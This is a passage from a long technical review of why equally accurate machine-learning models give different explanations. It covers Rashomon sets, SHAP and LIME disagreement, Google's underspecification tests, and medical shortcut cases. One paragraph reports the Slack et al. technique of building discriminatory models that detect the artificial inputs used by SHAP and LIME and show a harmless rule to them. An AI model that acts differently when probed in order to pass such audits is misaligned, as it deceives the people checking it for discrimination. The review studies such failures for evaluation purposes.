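Bensmail argues that the clusters don't simply separate strong penalties from weak ones, since each contains runs from the whole range of C. In one tumour split, the average C was 10.84 in one cluster and 12.20 in the other. Random draws from the range, on the study's logarithmic scale, would average about 10.9, so cluster membership looks unrelated to C. That is hard to reconcile with the method, because the training algorithm is deterministic. The same data and the same C always give the same model, and a tiny change in C should barely change the explanation. Bensmail doesn't explain how runs with nearly equal C could land in different clusters. Some other setting may have varied, or the C values may have been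 attached to the wrong runs when Bensmail merged the results.

Comparing individual predictions gives firmer evidence that the models differ. Bensmail took the most typical model from each cluster in one tumour split and compared their outputs on about 170 test cases. The predicted probability of malignancy differed by more than 0.1 in 76 cases and by more than 0.3 in 15. For one malignant tumour, one model gave a probability of 0.72 and the other 0.04, although both were about 95% accurate. In another split, the largest difference was about 0.05. So equally accurate models sometimes disagree widely about particular patients, whether the models form two families or a continuum.

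Bensmail also trained random forests, which average many decision trees and involve real randomness in training. In plots of 1,000 forests per split of the tumour data, the explanations form two partly overlapping regions. The forests usually agreed more closely about individual cases than the logistic regressions did, but their explanations still varied.

### Different models or different methods

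EvoXplain keeps the attribution method fixed and changes the model, but explanations can also disagree when the model stays fixed and the method changes. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney et al., 2026) shows this by explaining one positive prediction from a neural network that predicts diabetes in four ways. A method based on gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes) ranked a family history score first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. The patient's body mass index lowered the predicted risk according to SHAP but raised it according to LIME. Because the model and patient were the same each time, at least some of this disagreement comes from the methods.

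Earlier work had documented both kinds. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel compared models with similar overall performance on three risk-assessment datasets, using only explanation methods based on Shapley values (the game-theory formula behind SHAP). The models' explanations of a single case could differ widely and even contradict each other, and models that agreed on the prediction did not reliably agree on the explanation. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), Müller and colleagues varied the datasets, models and attribution methods. The amount of disagreement depended partly on how they tuned the models and how they measured similarity.

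A third source is random error in the method itself, since some versions of SHAP estimate their scores from a sample of cases. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured this error separately by counting how many of the 435 pairs among 30 inputs changed order noticeably often. When they repeated the SHAP calculation on one neural network, 47 pairs did, and a larger SHAP sample reduced that to 18. When they compared 20 separately trained networks, 380 did. A larger sample can therefore remove most of the sampling error, but it can't remove the differences between models.

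### Why no ranking suits every good model

Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement between models is unavoidable when inputs are collinear, or strongly correlated. Write φ_j(f) for the importance of input j in model f. They call a ranking of inputs

- faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f);
- stable if it is the same for every model;
- complete if, for every pair of inputs, it places one above the other.

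They assume what they call the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, the class contains a model f with φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and another f′ with φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′). By their theorem, no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once.

To prove this, suppose a ranking has all three properties. Since it is complete, it places one of the two inputs first, say j above k. Since it is stable, it does the same for f′. But k is more important than j in f′, so faithfulness to f′ requires k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places k above j instead, it conflicts with f in the same way. Caraker and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

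Under these definitions, no single ranking can be faithful to both models, even if it need not be complete. Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, while faithfulness to f′ requires the reverse. Tying the two inputs doesn't help, because the definition counts a tie as unfaithful to both models. There is a real choice between the three properties only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, which lets a ranking leave a pair tied but never reverse a model's order. Any two of the properties can then be achieved together. An ordinary SHAP ranking of one model is faithful and complete, alphabetical order is stable and complete, and a ranking with enough ties can be faithful and stable.

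The proof assumes that good models rank the inputs in opposite orders, so the premise matters more than the proof. The premise certainly holds when two inputs are interchangeable, as with the duplicate inputs in the Broward County section, because swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Correlation alone is not enough, because the inputs must also be similarly important. Caraker and colleagues tested loan data in which a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as credit history did, and consistently ranked above it. In their simulated credit data, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 and also never changed places. The paper's subtitle is therefore too broad, since it refers only to collinearity.

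For the rankings to disagree, something must also vary between training runs. XGBoost, a popular program that builds decision trees one after another, can train each tree on a random sample of the cases and inputs, and Caraker and colleagues used this option in their survey of public datasets. In a separate test without this sampling, 50 runs with different random seeds gave identical rankings. The rankings disagreed again when the models were trained on different subsets of the cases.

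The survey measured how often the problem occurs by training 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 datasets. In practice, a dataset counted as unstable if at least 3 of its 20 models disagreed with the rest about the order of two inputs whose correlation was above 0.5.

| Number of inputs | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |
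| All | 77 | 52 (68%) |

The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of inputs anywhere in the ranking, even if neither input mattered much. A dataset with a hundred inputs has far more pairs than one with ten, so it had more chances to be counted as unstable. The paper's introduction wrongly describes the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important input changes. But 20 models are too few to catch every pair near the threshold, so the survey probably missed some unstable datasets. When the team retested eight datasets with three sets of training settings, between 50% and 75% were unstable.

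Some unstable pairs matter little in practice. In about half of 50 XGBoost models trained on the tumour data, the perimeter of the largest nuclei ranked above their area, and in the rest the order was reversed. A pathologist would learn much the same from either order because both measurements describe size. The order matters more when someone has to act on it. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and Caraker and colleagues simulated such a lender with 10,000 applications and 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% would have received a different top reason from at least one of the models. The most common switch was between salary and bonus.

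### Reporting less or sampling more

Gabriel Laberge and colleagues had already proposed reporting only what all the good models agree on, in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2023). A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Suppose three equally good tumour models rank perimeter, area and texture as follows:

- perimeter, area, texture
- area, perimeter, texture
- perimeter, area, texture

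All three models rank perimeter and area above texture, so the partial order does too. It doesn't rank perimeter against area, because one model orders them differently from the other two.

Agreement between expert knowledge and a partial order shared by all the good models is better evidence than agreement with one model, because the analyst can't have obtained it by picking a convenient model. But if the data contain a mistake, all the good models may share it. Widening the tolerance for what counts as a good model can also remove statements from the order, though never add them, and a single extra model may remove one.

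Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging instead. Their method, DASH, trains perhaps 25 models and averages each input's SHAP scores across them. If the difference between two averages is small compared with its sampling error, the analyst reports a tie. In simulations, pairs of correlated inputs changed order in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models, but in 3% to 4% of comparisons between 25-model averages. A 25-model average requires 25 times as much training as a single model. It also ranks a pair when most but not all of the models agree, whereas a partial order would leave the pair unranked.

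Bensmail objects that averaging can produce a "ghost explanation". If half of the models rely on size and half on shape, the average gives size and shape equal importance, which may describe none of the models. The objection is fair if readers take the average to describe how some model works, but weaker if they take it to summarize what models trained on these data tend to use.

An analyst who wants to see the disagreement itself can collect a few good models that differ as much as possible. Li, Barnard and Deng (2026), in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, report that their sampler finds at least as wide a range of attributions as exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. The same team had described the technique in an earlier paper, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024). It starts from one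 trained model and leaves the inside of that model alone:

1. Choose how much extra error to tolerate.
2. Pick an input and alter its values slightly before they reach the model. The alteration and the original model together count as a new model.
3. Increase the alteration in small steps, saving the new model each time, until the error reaches the limit.
4. Repeat for every input, then compare how much the saved models rely on each one.

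The sampler works with almost any kind of model, because it needs only the model's outputs and errors. But the saved models are all variations on the first. If the first model ignores one of two duplicate inputs, altering that input doesn't change the model's output, so searching along that input will never find the equally good model that uses it. The true range is therefore at least as wide as the one the sampler finds.

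The 2026 paper also reports that the attributions agree with "accepted domain knowledge", even when the starting model is not the best available. The sampler is designed to produce varied attributions, so at least one is likely to look familiar to an expert. The paper's comparison with a synthetic problem with a known answer is better evidence that the method works.

### Telling two accurate models apart

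If good models work differently, a useful explanation should reveal the difference, so that a bank or a court can choose between them. Rawal and colleagues point out that a common way of grading explanations discourages this, because the grader fixes a "ground truth" ranking and gives high marks to explanations that resemble it. Suppose two linear models make similar predictions, one with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. Grades based on the order and sign of the inputs are the same for both, although the first input counts for relatively more in the first model. An expert who checks explanations of every model against the same mental list of risk factors is grading in the same way.

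Their alternative, AXE, grades an explanation by how well the inputs it names predict the model's own output. For a model that approves or rejects loans, it works like this:

1. Take one applicant and find the *n* inputs that the explanation ranks as most important for that applicant.
2. Ignore all the other inputs, and find the *k* applicants in the dataset who are most similar on those *n*.
3. Look up what the model decided for these neighbours, regardless of whether they actually repaid, and use the majority decision to guess what it decided for the first applicant.
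4. Repeat for every applicant, using the inputs named in that applicant's own explanation. The score is the share of correct guesses.

AXE uses only real cases, unlike SHAP and LIME, which feed a model artificial ones. Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that this lets a model's builder fool SHAP and LIME. They built models that discriminate by race or sex on real people but switch to a harmless rule when a case looks artificial. SHAP and LIME then mostly test the harmless rule, so they attribute the model's predictions to a harmless input.

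Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten of these models, using data on German loans, COMPAS scores and crime in US communities. For each model they wrote several competing explanations by hand. One correctly listed the sensitive input as most important, and the others listed either the decoy the model was built to display or an unrelated input. AXE scored the correct explanation between 0.96 and 1.00 and the decoys between 0.68 and 0.77, so the correct one scored higher for all ten models. They also tried two older measures, which are based on how much the output changes when the inputs are altered. One did not score the correct explanation above the others for three of the models, and the other did not for seven.

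The test was easy in one respect, because each model based its decisions on a single input. The use of race would be harder to detect in a model that combined it with ten other inputs. The method would also fail to distinguish race from a close proxy. If postcode matched race exactly in the data, explanations based on either would score equally well.

More fundamentally, AXE uses only the model's outputs on the dataset. If two models give the same output for every case, any given explanation will receive the same score for both, however differently they work inside. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to differ when the internal mechanisms do, but AXE can enforce this only when the mechanisms lead to different outputs. It can still catch a false explanation of a discriminatory model, which is what a regulator would most want from it.

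Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, asked whether differences between models' explanations correspond to differences in the models' behavior. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs, which is possible even when nobody knows the correct output. The team trained 85 models to predict California house prices and 85 to predict the quality ratings of red wines. They kept every model whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. They then explained each model with SHAP and LIME and slightly changed the inputs of 50 test cases to see whether the predictions changed as the explanations implied.

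The rankings were fairly reliable. Nudging the top-ranked input should change a prediction more than nudging the bottom-ranked one. This did not hold in only 6% of the house-price tests, but in 20% to 26% of the wine tests, where many of the inputs are related chemical measurements. The sizes of the scores were less reliable. If one input's score is twice another's, nudging it should have about twice the effect, but this did not hold in 33% to 70% of tests.

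If SHAP ranks income first for one house-price model and location first for another, the first model should react more strongly to income and the second to location. SHAP ranked different inputs first in only 10% of house-price comparisons and 12% of wine comparisons. In those cases, the expected difference in behaviour was missing 76% of the time for house prices and 66% for wine. Spieker and colleagues describe these rates as close to the result for random scores, and suggest that many differences between explanations of good models come from the explanation method rather than the models.

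That conclusion may be too strong, because SHAP and a nudge don't measure quite the same thing. In a linear model, an input's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the case's value and the average. A district with average income gets an income score near zero, even if a small rise in income would change the predicted price a lot. The test would count this as a failure, even though the SHAP score is correct. Still, the result is a reason for caution in studies such as EvoXplain. Different SHAP rankings don't establish that two models work differently, so an analyst should also look for a difference in behaviour.

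LIME ranked the same input first for nearly every model. For the wines, the top input differed in fewer than 1% of comparisons, even though the good models came from two different families. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one input dominates in all of them or LIME's simple approximations hide the differences. Either way, an analyst who used only LIME would have seen a stable explanation and might have taken it as evidence about wine.

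### Facts about the world and facts about one model

Leif Hancox-Li's *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations: Does It Matter?* (2020) argues that how much stability matters depends on what people want from an explanation. If they want to learn about real patterns in the world, an explanation that changes from one good model to the next is a bad sign, because the data evidently haven't settled which patterns are real. If they want to know how one particular model reached its output, what other models would have done matters much less.

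On this view, Bensmail's results are a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether the size or the shape of nuclei is the better sign of cancer, but less of a problem for an engineer who needs to find out why a hospital's software misread a particular scan. The engineer needs a faithful explanation of that software, and the other 999 models are irrelevant. Caraker and colleagues partly agree, noting that a fixed training procedure with a fixed seed always gives the same ranking, and that instability appears only when someone retrains, audits or compares models.

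Organisations retrain their models, and people act on explanations in the meantime. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that the main reason was a low salary. The applicant finds a job with a higher salary and a smaller bonus, and applies again a year later. By then the lender has retrained the model on similar data, and the new version relies more on bonuses. The first explanation may have been perfectly faithful to the old model. The applicant never asked what causes people to default in general, but they did need an explanation that would hold for the next model.

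## Google's tests of identically trained models

The lender in that example retrained on slightly different data, but a model's behaviour can also change when the data stay the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The team of forty, most of them at Google, repeatedly retrained image classifiers, medical models and language models of the kind that companies put into products. Each time they changed only something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. This number determines the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. After confirming that the copies of each model did about equally well on held-out cases, the team compared them on stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal behaviour that held-out accuracy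 doesn't measure.

Only the random seed changed, so differences between the copies can't come from the data or the design of the network. Held-out accuracy was nearly equal, so they can't come from a failed training run either. The team also checked that the copies' scores on a stress test varied widely, that held-out accuracy did not predict which copies would do well on it, and that the differences were too consistent to be sampling noise.

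Google's researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying photographs, with 50 different random seeds. The copies classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelation reduced every copy's accuracy, but some copies lost much more than others, and accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which ones.

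### The early days of an epidemic

The simplest example in the paper doesn't involve a neural network. Epidemiologists often divide a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and model the number infected like this:

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The first term is the rate of new infections and the second is the rate of recoveries. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with this model, then tried to recover β and D from the early infection counts. The form of the model was therefore exactly right, and they only had to estimate the two parameters.

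Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can estimate that rate from the counts, but not β or D separately. If the rate is 0.2 per day, these three invented diseases all fit. The last column gives the peak from the model's formula, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD.

| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate | Share of population infected at the peak |
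|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 48% |

A fitting program still returns a single answer. It starts from a guess for D and adjusts both numbers until the error stops shrinking, so which of the well-fitting pairs it returns depends on that guess. In the simulations, changing the initial guess produced a wide variety of forecasts, including two whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

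With D = 1 the disease is very contagious but brief, and with D = 20 it is less contagious but lasts longer. Doctors know diseases of both kinds, so either account would sound plausible. Epidemiologists narrow down D with data on infected patients and β with data on how people mix. Expert knowledge helps here because it adds measurements that the case counts lack.

### Three kinds of stress test

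D'Amour and colleagues ran a stratified test, which compares accuracy across groups of test cases, on ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They grouped the cases by skin type. Within some skin types, accuracy varied more from copy to copy than it did overall, so some copies would have looked less fair than others. The evidence is weak because accuracy in small groups varies more by chance, and the variation was larger than chance would easily explain in only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). With four independent tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

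A shifted test uses new cases that differ from the training data in a known way. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test set. The new camera's set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but sampling noise alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.007).

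A contrastive test changes one detail of a case and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The team applied this test to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained BERT from scratch with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each model (trained it further for a particular task) 20 separate times to score how similar two sentences are. The scores of all 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90.

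For the stress test, they compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model without gender associations would give both pairs the same score. The gap between the tested models' scores tended to follow the actual share of women in each profession, with a correlation of about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. More accurate models were only slightly more likely to have a strong correlation, so a model could learn the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

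### Genetic scores and kidney warnings

A genetic risk score adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers often sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each. Choosing a variant from a cluster poses the same problem as choosing between the two copies of x. D'Amour and colleagues used 129 clusters to build 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye. One score used the variants that a standard program selects, and the others each used one variant picked at random from each cluster. They fitted all the scores to 82,309 people from UK Biobank, a large health database, whose genetic profiles were typical of British participants.

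The 1,000 scores were about equally accurate on held-out people from the same British group. Their accuracy varied far more on 14,898 people with other genetic profiles, and a score's rank in the British group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135). The standard program's choice was slightly better than the random picks in the British group but no better in the other. Variants that nearly always occur together in one population can occur together less often in another, where a score's accuracy then depends on which of them it uses.

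The team also tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood, which is measured in a routine morning test for most patients. Extra tests later in the day are often for patients who need closer monitoring. The rate of kidney injury was 9.2% among creatinine readings taken after 6 p.m. and 5.4% among those taken between 6 a.m. and noon, even though the condition was about equally common at all hours. A model can therefore gain accuracy by using the hospital's testing schedule as well as signs of the patient's kidney function, but the schedule may be different at another hospital.

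The team trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs. They then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and deleting blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Overall performance fell a little and varied slightly more between versions.

The difference was clearer in individual decisions. For two versions that differed only in their seed, the team moved early-morning readings to the afternoon and deleted the extra tests. One version reversed 1,794 of its decisions and the other reversed 1,970, but they shared only 526 reversals. There were about 333,000 early-morning readings, so the great majority of decisions stayed the same, but the seed largely determined which patients the change affected.

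### When the best model must use a bad cue

Other models fail on new data because a bad cue predicts the training labels so well that the most accurate model has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so a model that ignored the ink would have done worse on held-out photographs. But the ink would be missing if a clinic ran the model before a doctor had marked the lesion. Hospital markings on X-rays can mislead a model in the same way.

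A failure is underspecified when an equally accurate model would have avoided the bad cue but nothing in the training procedure favoured that model. BERT's gender associations are an example, because some copies were about as accurate as others but had much weaker associations.

Retraining a model with different seeds helps to distinguish structural failures from those caused by underspecification. The copies should all show a structural failure to about the same degree, but vary in how badly they show an underspecified one. A single stress test can reveal both kinds of failure, as the test with pixelated photographs did.

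The distinction also affects the remedy, because avoiding the bad cue lowers held-out accuracy if the failure is structural but need not if it comes from underspecification. In a preliminary experiment, the team retrained the kidney model without the time of day. It scored 0.368 on their measure of predictive performance, slightly above the original versions' range of 0.346 to 0.366. But the team could still infer the time of day from the new model's internal activity with 85% accuracy, because other inputs carried the same information, much as a count of prior offences partly stands in for race.

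### What one training run can show

D'Amour and colleagues measured how models behaved and did not compare explanations of them. But if moving a blood test from morning to afternoon changes one copy's decisions and not another's, a complete and faithful explanation of the first cannot also be faithful to the second. An explanation taken from a single training run may therefore describe behavior that arose only from the random seed.

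Suppose an analyst trains the kidney model once and finds that it relies on creatinine levels and ignores the time of day, as a kidney specialist would hope. If the explanation is faithful, this is a good sign about that copy, but only weak evidence that the training procedure reliably produces such copies. A procedure that produced them in only half of all runs would still have an even chance of giving this result. Ten such copies in ten runs would be much stronger evidence, because that same procedure would produce them only about once in 1,000 sets of ten runs.

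However, repeated training does not expose a structural failure. Every copy trained on the inked photographs would probably rely on the ink, so the explanations would agree.

Hinns and colleagues have proposed detecting underspecification by looking for differences in feature attributions between models produced by the same procedure, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer prediction. Bensmail's clusters of explanations are evidence of this kind, though a stress test is needed to confirm that the models behave differently.

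### Whether larger models vary less

BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The closest recent repeat of the Google design is *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026), which fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a larger model that transcribes speech, six times on 460 hours of audiobooks. All six runs began from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and the random noise that training adds.

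On held-out audiobooks, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that did best on audiobooks did worst on this one. The seed also affected fairness. In a third dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the most errors, varied by 4.68 points across the six copies.

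With a version four times as large, the ranges were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Scale may have helped, but the larger version had only three runs, and the range across three runs is typically about a third narrower than across six, even if size makes no difference. Training on more, and more varied, recordings reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied the effect of scale more systematically. They trained language models with different seeds and measured how much averaging their predictions reduced the error. Averaging models that made identical predictions would not reduce the error, so a larger reduction means more disagreement. Disagreement fell roughly in proportion to N^−γ, where N is model size and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in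 size therefore reduces disagreement by only 17% to 37%. Disagreement was higher on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas.

The largest models they compared across seeds belong to a family called Delphi. Disagreement fell by nearly half between the versions with 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters, a 22-fold increase in size. The larger versions also had more training data, so size may not explain the whole drop. If the trend continued to 671 billion parameters, the size of the large open model DeepSeek-V3, disagreement would fall by a little more than half from its level at 9.7 billion, but a good deal would remain.

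Average scores can hide this disagreement. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two with unstable training. But on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel studied half of these runs. The larger models' predictions grew more alike late in training, but the smallest models' predictions never did. Runs differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most of a text's subject matter.

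Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a larger model can learn a skill reliably when a smaller one doesn't. They reset the final layers of two Qwen2.5 language models 80 times each, retraining after each reset on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs of the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) learned to answer in multiple-choice format and others didn't. All the runs of the larger model (1.5 billion) learned it. They argue that a larger model is more likely to learn a given skill, so its runs could still differ on a harder one.

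Seeds can also change conclusions about training methods. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the method under study changed a 3-billion-parameter model's grammar score by −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the seed. The method improved results on other kinds of task with all three seeds.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Two runs scored about 76 on their Greek reasoning test and the third scored 68.7. This is not underspecification in the strict sense, because the main test score changed. But all three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, as in the training examples. An explanation of that behavior from any one run would probably have held for the other two. An explanation of how the model solved logic problems might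 not have, since the third run scored 35.6 on logic and the others scored 54.0 and 56.2.

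## Pneumonia and COVID-19 models: explanations that contradict medicine

An expert's objection to an explanation sometimes exposes a structural failure that retraining does not reveal. An explanation that contradicts expert knowledge may therefore be better evidence about a model than one that agrees with it.

The best-known example of a model contradicting medicine comes from a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of the models, which consisted of readable if-then rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. But asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous without hospital care.

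The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of asthma patients would die if sent home, 6% die in intensive care, and 11% of other patients die under ordinary care. The records contain only the 6% and the 11%, so an accurate model gives asthma patients the lower risk. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, the death rate among its asthma patients would rise from 6% towards 20%.

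Accuracy on held-out patients doesn't reveal this, because those patients received the same care as the training patients. The doctors' objection was therefore strong evidence against using the model to decide admissions, but it was not evidence that the model described the records inaccurately.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without that input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also receive unusually aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single coefficient that a person could find and change.

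### A model that doctors can edit

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

log-odds of death = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_j is a curve that assigns a risk score to every value of one input, and each f_jk is a grid that does the same for a pair of inputs. The model adds up a patient's scores from all 56 curves and grids. Doctors can inspect all of them, and they are faithful explanations because they are the model itself. Readability did not reduce accuracy here, as the model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

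The asthma curve again lowered the risk. An average patient has a total score of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If asthma contributed −0.3 (an invented figure), the predicted risk would fall to 7.6%. A doctor can set the asthma score to zero, which restores the 10%, or to a positive value such as +0.3, which gives 13%. The conflict with medical knowledge shows that the curve needs changing but not what the right value is. The right value has to come from outside the dataset, which contains little information about asthma patients treated at home.

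Deleting the curve also differs from retraining without the asthma input. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without an input can change the remaining curves, because inputs are correlated. A retrained model might recover part of the asthma pattern from wheezing, another of the 46 inputs.

The additive model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they leave the question open. They are less suspicious of the curves that look medically plausible. Cancer sharply raised the predicted risk, and they suggest several medical reasons, such as drugs that suppress the immune system. Treatment could have distorted that curve as well, if doctors treated some terminally ill patients less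 aggressively, but the paper does not mention this.

### X-rays that reveal where they came from

X-rays can also show signs of treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Patients without a drain are the ones who may still need a diagnosis. The gap was smaller (0.840 against 0.812) for classifiers built on MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. But Pedersen and colleagues checked five images labelled as having no drain and found drains in three, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

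During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built thousands of models to detect the disease in chest scans. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) audited this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They suspected the data before seeing any explanation. Because the disease was new, developers had often taken all their COVID-19 images from one collection and all their other images from another. A model could do well by recognising which collection an image came from, regardless of how the lungs looked.

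The team trained hundreds of networks that followed the published designs. The networks did well on held-out images from their own source, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). The team also trained networks on images from a single region, which should have been safer, but those networks lost accuracy on outside images too.

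The drop showed that something was wrong but not what the networks were using, so the team made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the image corners, the diaphragm, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Janizek warned that a model might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images." For example, if one map in five looks wrong, an analyst who checks five maps has a 33% chance of seeing nothing odd.

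DeGrave and colleagues supplemented the maps with two experiments, both described in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. In one, they swapped the text markers within pairs of X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and found that the models' performance depended on the markers. In the other, they used generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The alterations usually changed the original models' predictions, so they must have included features that the models used.

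In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) report exact figures for a similar comparison. They trained one network on COVIDx, a public collection, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months.

| Training data | AUC on the same source | AUC on three outside collections |
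|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the COVIDx network was using contrast and sharpness, which vary with the machine and its settings. Saliency maps are poorly suited to finding such cues, which are spread over the whole image, so the team took normal chest X-rays from 2011 to 2016, altered the contrast of a random half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. They did the same for sharpness. They then tested whether the two networks could separate COVID-19 cases from the others. On the Henry Ford images, both performed close to chance, as they should have. On COVIDx, they reached AUCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness, although neither had been trained on any COVID-19 patients.

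### Cues that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had a good idea of which cues to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a bad cue to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They planted cues in three sets of images (hand X-rays for estimating a child's bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs). The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class, such as children before puberty.

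To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the team added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the planted class. They labeled a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

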